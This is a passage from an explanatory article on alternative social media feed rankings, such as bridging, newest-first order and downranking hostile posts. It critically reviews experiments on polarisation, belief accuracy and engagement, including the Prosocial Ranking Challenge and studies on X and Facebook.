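| Favouring posts approved across divides (bridging) | Social proof from one's own side; attention to hostility | A post needs approval from people who usually disagree |
| Newest-first order | Social proof | Popularity no longer decides a post's position |
| Hiding counts | Social proof | Users judge a post without seeing how many others liked it |
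| Adding friction | Preferring a reward now | A pause or prompt gives the user a chance to stop |
| Editable profiles in plain language | Whichever one the user notices | The user reads what the system has inferred and corrects it |

The Danish trial with teenagers gives some support for adding friction. Hiding counts would not change how popularity affects the order of a list. Researchers have so far tested the penalty for shifting users' tastes only in simulation.

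The effect of a survey answer on the ranking depends on its weight. In the first section's invented example, an indignant news item scored 0.84 and a friend's holiday photo 0.76. Suppose the platform adds w × P(the user would call the post worth their time) to each score, and this probability is 40 per cent for the news item and 60 per cent for the photo. The photo then ranks above the news item only if w exceeds 0.4.

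One version of bridging scores a post by the lower of two groups' ratings. A post that Democrats rate 5 out of 5 and Republicans rate 1 scores 1, while a post that both rate 3 scores 3. X uses a related method to choose which Community Notes (users' corrections to posts) to display.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. They took three from a competition among researchers and chose the other two themselves. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the American presidential election. Of the 9,386 adults who took part, 2,729 kept the platforms' normal rankings.

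Participants installed a browser extension. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which returned them in a new order, sometimes with posts added or removed. The server took half a second for everyone, so differences in delay could not explain the results.

"Uprank Bridging" ranked posts and comments higher if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another version also ranked insults and moral outrage lower. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political posts with ones that readers might not expect, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would find valuable. "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets with varied political leanings, up to 15 per cent of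 the feed.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015* | −0.025* | −0.30* | +0.15* | −0.19* |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016* | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020* | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011* | −0.010* | +0.06* | −0.51 | +0.01* |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19* | −0.04* |
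| All five, as published | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

*Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and a negative figure for experience means a worse one. The last three columns give minutes of active use a day. An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from chance.*

The polarisation index combines how warmly people feel towards each party's supporters with how comfortable they would be being friends with them. A fall of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The margin of error is nearly as large as the estimated effect, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

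The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues compare this to undoing two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarisation. Taken alone, though, the change is not statistically significant by the usual threshold, and about half of it seems to have come from people cooling towards their own party.

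Two of the five rankings clearly reduced polarisation, but the experiment was too small to show that they work better than the other three. We can learn little from the weak result for Diverse Approval about posts that both sides really approve of, because the researchers relied on a language model's guesses about approval and did not systematically check them.

The published totals for time also warrant caution. The paper gives nearly the same figures for all five rankings together as for the two Uprank Bridging versions alone, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A simple average of the five effects gives a loss of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a gain of only 0.13 on X.

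People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse. The survey asked whether they had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings account for most of the decline. Both brought in posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts they might have valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had no real chance to try the rankings on users first. Northwestern University's Bluesky experiment showed that changing the ranking doesn't have to make people's experience worse.

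A ranking that makes people less hostile may be good for a country, but these users did not report being better served, which matters for judging whether a feed exploits them. The researchers had replaced the platforms' goal with their own, which was not necessarily what each participant wanted from a feed.

### The outcomes that did not change

The team had planned ten main outcomes and merged two of them into the experience index. Apart from that index, polarisation and active time, none showed a clear effect:

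- wellbeing
- empathy for the other side
- support for political violence
- beliefs about the other side's support for violence
- knowledge of the news
- negative emotions while using the platforms

A secondary measure, trust in other people, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

Even the Add News ranking did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Across all five rankings, Republicans became worse at it by 0.15 standard deviations. With so many subgroups and outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance.

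The browser extension also limited what the experiment could find. It did not work on phones, where most people do most of their scrolling. Recruits had to do at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer, where they averaged only about eight and a half minutes a day across the three sites. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 completed the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates whichever ranking they had, so the comparison remains fair, but the volunteers who stayed may not resemble other users.

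An extension also can't change what anyone posts. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted these rankings for everyone, because people would see calmer posts from their friends and creators would have a reason to write them. That is plausible, although creators who learned to provoke comments could presumably learn to game a compassion classifier too. Some of the team are now building tools to let Bluesky users choose such feeds.

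### Removing hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) made a narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in November 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to compromise. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

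After three days of ordinary use, a browser extension spent a week pushing these posts far down the feed for some people and adding more of them for others. Each group had its own comparison group. The study ran in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 Americans completed it. People who saw 91 per cent fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, and people who saw 23 per cent more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did.

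People shown fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness while scrolling, on a 100-point scale. Those who were shown more hostile posts reported increases of similar size. The survey at the end found no clear difference in emotions, so these effects probably passed quickly. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

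### Ranking rules and accurate beliefs

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, studied beliefs instead of feelings. They published the full version in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. First, 500 Americans voted up, voted down or passed on 72 short arguments about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

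Another 1,000 people rated their belief on each topic from 0 to 100, read three of the arguments, and rated it again. One of five rules chose the arguments:

- at random
- the most votes of either kind
- the most upvotes from the reader's own political side
- the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes (bridging)
- the most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own side, which the researchers call intelligence-based ranking

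For the forecasts, they measured accuracy in two ways, with the truth set at 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

collective error = (truth − average belief)²

individual error = average of (truth − each person's belief)²

Suppose two people put the likelihood of an event at 40% and 80%, and the event happens. Their average is 60%, so the collective squared error is 1,600, while the average individual squared error is (3,600 + 400)/2, or 2,000. If they talk and both settle on 60%, the individual error falls to 1,600 but the collective error does not change. A feed can therefore bring people's estimates closer together without making the group's average more accurate.

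Ranking by upvotes from the reader's own side, the rule most like a commercial feed, left people more polarised and less accurate than any other rule. They still rated the posts it showed them as more insightful, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. Bridging-based ranking increased agreement in some cases, and intelligence-based ranking made factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement-based ranking did.

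The results varied considerably by topic, and three forecasts are weak evidence that a rule improves accuracy in general. People also restated their beliefs right after reading, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. The bridging rule is also flawed because it ranks arguments only by how balanced their upvotes are. An argument with 10 upvotes from each side ranks above one with 200 from liberals and 180 from conservatives. A rule that also required many upvotes might have done better.

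### Why the Meta experiments found no change in attitudes

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta ran several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. They gave some users a newest-first feed for three months. In other experiments they removed reshared posts, showed less from like-minded sources, or took out political advertisements. Stray and colleagues note that none of these changes detectably affected polarisation or other political attitudes.

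The results most likely differ because the teams changed different things. A newest-first feed removes the algorithm's boost to provocative posts, but it still shows every angry post from the accounts a person follows. Reducing posts from like-minded sources makes room for posts from the other side, which may be the most irritating ones. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge mostly added or raised posts chosen to be constructive.

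An algorithm's effects can also last after a user switches it off. Gauthier and colleagues found a political shift among X users they moved to the algorithmic feed, but no corresponding shift among users they moved off it. The users moved to the algorithmic feed had begun following more conservative activists, and turning off the algorithm does not unfollow those accounts. A newest-first feed would now show these users 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also differ in how easily a feed influences them.

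An effect appeared after one week on X and none after three months on Meta's platforms, so an experiment's length alone doesn't explain the pattern, though it may help explain the size of the effects. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment, when any change in feeling was fresh. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the final survey came three or four months after the new rankings started. Exposure to the new rankings also differed. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in a web browser, whereas the Challenge's participants could keep using their usual feeds on their phones.

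The studies also measured different things. Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party, whereas the Challenge's 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between the two parties, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between parties, but they did find a shift in views on policy and current events, which they would have missed if they had measured only hostility.

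Surveys of individuals can miss changes in the network as a whole, since a new ranking could alter public debate while each person's answers stay much the same. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) fits a model to Italian political retweets from 2018 to 2022 and simulates a newest-first feed for everyone. In every simulated month, users spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of different camps overlapped more. The model leaves out any change in what politicians and outlets post, and it tends to exaggerate how segregated the real audiences were.

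### What the platform loses

Showing the newest posts first usually reduces engagement. It did so on Facebook and Instagram, and Pisani and colleagues' simulation predicts a modest drop. On X, engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations over about seven weeks among people who switched to the algorithmic feed. It fell by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left that feed, but this drop could be due to chance.

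The Prosocial Ranking Challenge paper claims in its subtitle to reduce polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". On the simple averages, desktop time fell by about 5 per cent on Facebook and 7 per cent on Reddit, but rose by 4 per cent on X. Few executives would consider a 5 per cent loss small. The gain on X suggests that the platform's own ranking was not holding users' attention as much as it could. The researchers don't know why X differed. Diverse Approval instead cut time on X by about a sixth and left time on Facebook and Reddit roughly unchanged.

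Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement when they ranked hostile posts lower. But participants who saw the reranked feed liked 4.2 per cent of posts, against 5.0 per cent in the comparison group, and reposted 0.46 per cent, against 0.74 per cent. Those differences would matter to a platform if they were real, but the study was too small to tell whether they were.

A week is also a short time to judge how users will respond. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so their figures are a better guide to lasting losses in time spent. But the people they studied could still use the old feed on their phones, and a platform that changed the feed everywhere at once might lose more time or less.

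Pisani and colleagues searched their model for a ranking that would raise engagement while also broadening attention and reducing segregation. They found one, but it broadened attention and reduced segregation only about a tenth as much as newest-first order did. A company that accepts only changes that raise engagement may therefore have to settle for very modest improvements in the other two.

Burton's co-author Philipp Lorenz-Spreen says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) that a better algorithm has little value "if users just leave the platform". Burton and colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary if platforms see alternatives as a threat to their business. A rule that applied to every large platform would at least keep those that improved their feeds from losing users to rivals that had not.

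### Why asking people can fail

Instead of ranking by engagement, platforms could ask users what they want, but many won't answer. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge put one question a week in participants' feeds and showed it on up to three days. It found no effects on these questions, possibly because too few people replied, even though the participants had volunteered for the study. If an ordinary user answered one weekly question in five and saw a hundred posts a day, the platform would collect about ten answers a year, compared with 36,500 views, skips and pauses. The platform has to train a model to guess the missing answers, and if the people who reply are unusual, their wishes will shape everyone else's feed.

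Users who do say what they want to see may ask for more of their own side. Burton and colleagues told participants to upvote an argument if they agreed with it or thought more people should see it. Participants upvoted 57 per cent of arguments that matched their existing belief and 24 per cent of those that did not. Similarly, in the Twitter audit, ranking by stated wishes left hostility towards the other party about as common as before. Burton's participants also gave good ratings to the feed that misled them most, so a platform that relied on those ratings would have kept it.

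A feed setting affects only the people who change it. In 2023 X offered its newest-first feed in a tab beside the algorithmic one, and 24 per cent of Gauthier and colleagues' participants said they used it, a substantial minority for an option that users had to choose. These participants were slightly older than the rest, more likely to have been to college, and used X more often, so such a setting may mostly reach people who already pay attention to how they use the service.

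A taste profile written in ordinary words might be easier to use than a page of switches. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates such profiles for films, music and clothes. For films, one model generates a short description from each trailer, and another combines the descriptions of everything a user has watched into a summary of their taste. The system then converts the summary into the numbers that a conventional recommender uses, so editing the summary changes the recommendations. Its recommendations were about as accurate as those of standard systems. Instagram already lets people adjust or reset the interests it uses to recommend Reels, its short videos.

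Someone who reads in their profile summary that they "often watch videos about extreme dieting" may learn something they would never have learned from a "not interested" button. They still have to open the profile, recognise the problem and want to fix it. Öncel and colleagues tested their system by having a language model add topics to the summaries or remove them, so nobody yet knows how many real users would edit their own.
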